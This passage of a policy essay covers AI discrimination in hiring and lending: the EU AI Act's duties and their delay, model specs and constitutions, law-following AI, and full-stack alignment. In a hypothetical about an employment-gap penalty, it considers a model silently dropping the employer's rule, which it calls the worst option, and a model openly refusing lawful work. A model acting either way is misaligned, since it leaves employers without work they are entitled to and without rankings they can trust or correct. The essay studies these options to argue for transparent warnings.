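The European Union's AI Act divides duties between developers and deployers in advance, which leaves each less room to blame the other. It classes systems for hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Under Article 10, the developer of such a system must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them.

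The deployer's duties are more practical. According to *Article 26*, the European Commission's summary of them, deployers must arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people about decisions made with its help. Lenders that use AI to score borrowers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, which the Act doesn't require of most private employers. Korinek and Balwit recommend similar assessments, modelled on the environmental studies that governments require before building a highway or an airport.

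The Act binds companies, but many of its duties are requirements that their systems must meet. A developer like Ted would have to look for bias in his data even though he meant well. Logs could also help settle disputes, such as whether Workday's features scored a particular applicant, if someone requested the logs in time.

None of these duties applies to hiring or lending systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in July an amending regulation postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The main reason was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, a system that conforms to the official standards is presumed to comply, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

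Cooley explains that a developer that lawfully sells a system before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without additional obligations, unless it changes the design significantly. If reducing an old screener's bias required a significant redesign, the vendor would become subject to all of the new duties, which gives it a reason to leave the screener unchanged.

The amended Act also lets companies process especially sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. The limit protects privacy, but a developer that reads it too cautiously could, like Mobley's expert, lack the data to check for discrimination.

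### Rules inside the model

An employer that pastes résumés into a general-purpose language model may have no specialist vendor to share its duties. The model's developer can't supervise every employer, but it can train the model to follow certain rules whichever employer uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how they want their models to behave.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, its models should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Versions from 2025 also prohibited the models from discriminating based on protected traits.

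Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, limits what a company can make Claude do to users. Claude should not facilitate clearly illegal actions against them, such as illegal discrimination. This protection doesn't clearly extend to a job applicant whose résumé an employer pastes into Claude, because she isn't a user. For people who aren't users, the constitution relies more on Claude's judgement about harms and benefits. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but obeys the safety codes that protect others.

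Both documents are company policies. The companies can rewrite them, as OpenAI did in October, and a rejected applicant can't sue an employer for ignoring them. The models may also fail to behave as the documents describe. For example, the dialect penalty that Törnberg found appeared in models from both companies.

In 2025, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal called "law-following AI". An AI agent would obey its operator but refuse illegal orders, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would place duties on the agent itself. They focus on core parts of constitutional and criminal law, so applying the idea to hiring goes beyond their central cases.

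Part of the argument is that replacing people with AI can remove a check on the operator. An official who receives an illegal order may refuse it, leak it or fear prison, but an agent trained only to obey does none of these things. Similarly, a bank that once needed 200 loan officers to carry out a racist lending policy might now need only to give a model one instruction.

Rules built into a model are better suited to preventing direct discrimination than indirect discrimination. A model can recognise an instruction to reject Black tenants from a single sentence. But the unequal effect of a neutral criterion shows only across many applicants, so a model that reads one résumé at a time can't detect it. The model also can't check whether the employer has the evidence that would justify the criterion in court. Only the employer or its vendor can collect the figures across applicants, so companies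 need duties of their own even when their models follow every rule.

### A lawful request that seems unfair

Suppose an employer asks a language model to score job applicants and deduct 10 points from anyone with a gap of more than six months in their work history. The employer's records show that people with such gaps tend to leave sooner, and we assume the rule is lawful. One applicant's score falls from 78 to 68 because she spent a year caring for her father, which puts her below a man with 70. The model classifies the deduction as unfair by the standards it was trained on, because many gaps are due to illness or caring for relatives.

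Employment gaps have also come up in Mobley's case. According to HR Dive, an amended complaint alleges that Workday's tools use these gaps, and that the gaps commonly correlate with conditions such as cancer and asthma.

A model that simply follows the law would apply the deduction. Korinek and Balwit's formal criterion also permits this, because people disagree about whether employers should consider such gaps. But the developer could design the model to respond in other ways.

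The worst option would be for the model to leave out the deduction without telling anyone. The employer would get a ranking it hadn't asked for and couldn't correct, and could no longer rely on the model for anything else. Refusing openly would at least be honest, but the employer could make the same deduction in a spreadsheet, so refusal might not help the applicant. The developer would also be imposing its view of a contested question on every employer that uses its model.

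A better response would be to produce the ranking, list the applicants who lost places because of the deduction, and suggest that the employer ask them about their gaps. The employer might then realise that it never meant to penalise someone for looking after her father. In that case the original ranking was technically misaligned, and the employer can fix it because of the warning. If the employer keeps the rule, it does so knowingly and can't later blame the software.

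Such a warning is useful only if someone reads it. An employer that processes 10,000 résumés automatically may store the warnings in a file that nobody opens, which is one reason to require human oversight as well.

The answer would change if the employer told the model to deduct points only for gaps due to maternity leave. That would be sex discrimination under the law of many countries, and few people would defend it, so the model should refuse.

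### Companies as judges of social norms

Ball and Hackemann objected in 2026 that rules of this kind make companies the judges of social norms and can be used for censorship. Their concern is serious because a few developers supply models to an enormous number of people, so one company's view of what is harmful can affect conversations that no legislature has considered. A government that wanted to silence its critics might also find it easier to pressure those few companies than every newspaper and website. If a developer's rule is mistaken, the mistake affects everyone who uses the model.

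Well-intentioned rules can backfire. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs. It attributes such problems to writing values down as ordinary text, without structure that would help a model apply them in a new context.

Telling models to follow the law would transfer some power from companies to legislatures. But companies would still have to interpret vague laws, and the laws themselves may be unjust. In a country with segregation laws, a law-following system would refuse to lend to Black families in White districts even if everyone at the bank wanted to approve the loans, whereas a human loan officer could quietly break the law.

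The reply to the objection is that a system without such rules serves whoever runs it. A government that might pressure developers to censor its critics could also use an obedient model to read everyone's messages, without having to find thousands of people willing to do it. Developers would still influence norms if they wrote no rules, because a model also picks up norms from its training text and from the people who rate its answers.

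The censorship objection is strongest against rules about what people may say, ask or read, especially on questions that divide society. It is much weaker against a rule that stops a model from rejecting tenants because of their race. Such a rule restricts nobody's speech, almost everyone accepts it, and in most places the law already requires landlords to follow it. Developers can reduce the danger of censorship by having models refuse only in cases like this, publishing their rules, and leaving contested questions to operators, who have to answer to courts and voters.

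### Changing the institution

Some harms would remain even if every operator and every model followed the rules. For example, when an industry judges health algorithms by how well they predict cost, as the Society of Actuaries did, a manufacturer that switches to predicting illness may look worse than its rivals. A fine or a refusal by the model would not change what the industry measures.

Edelman and colleagues propose "full-stack alignment", aligning AI systems and the institutions around them together with what people value. They argue that each level of a society can distort the values it receives from the level below. For example, a user wants meaningful connection with other people. The recommender system measures this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. By the end, little of what the user wanted is left. A better recommender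 can't fix this if the company still needs the revenue.

Institutions may also be too slow to correct the problem. Edelman and colleagues point out that democratic feedback and regulation can take years or decades while technology changes quickly. For example, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the act's rules for hiring systems will not apply until the end of 2027.

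One proposed remedy is to give AI systems and institutions "thick models of value", which record why people care about something as well as what they choose. A preference ranking can't distinguish someone who puts her career first out of ambition from someone who does so under pressure. It also can't represent the abolition of slavery as progress, because it records only that people's preferences changed. A thick model would include the reasons for the change, such as the equal dignity of every person, and could apply them to new cases.

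Unlike rules for operators or models, this approach explains how well-behaved companies with well-behaved systems can still produce results that few people want. But it leaves open who decides what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from fads and addictions without imposing a single vision of a good life. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains what people can say without choosing it for them. Yet someone who scrolls through videos for three hours a night may insist that she enjoys it, and classifying her habit as an addiction would involve a judgment about how she should live.

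A better model of what people value also doesn't give a company a reason to act on it. The indifferent Mark could have a perfect record of his users' deepest values and still maximise engagement. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

More familiar tools, such as taxes, can change some incentives now. Korinek and Balwit suggest taxing activities that are harmful in excess but shouldn't be banned. An agency flooded with AI-written comments could accept one free comment from each resident and charge for any more, which would discourage mass submissions while still letting people who can't afford to pay comment. The same approach would be wrong for racial discrimination, because a landlord who could afford the tax could keep rejecting Black tenants.

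LaCroix emphasises a different change, giving the people affected by a system a way to contest its objectives and evaluation. For the health software, this could mean letting patients and the nurses who run the care programmes help decide what the industry's comparisons measure.
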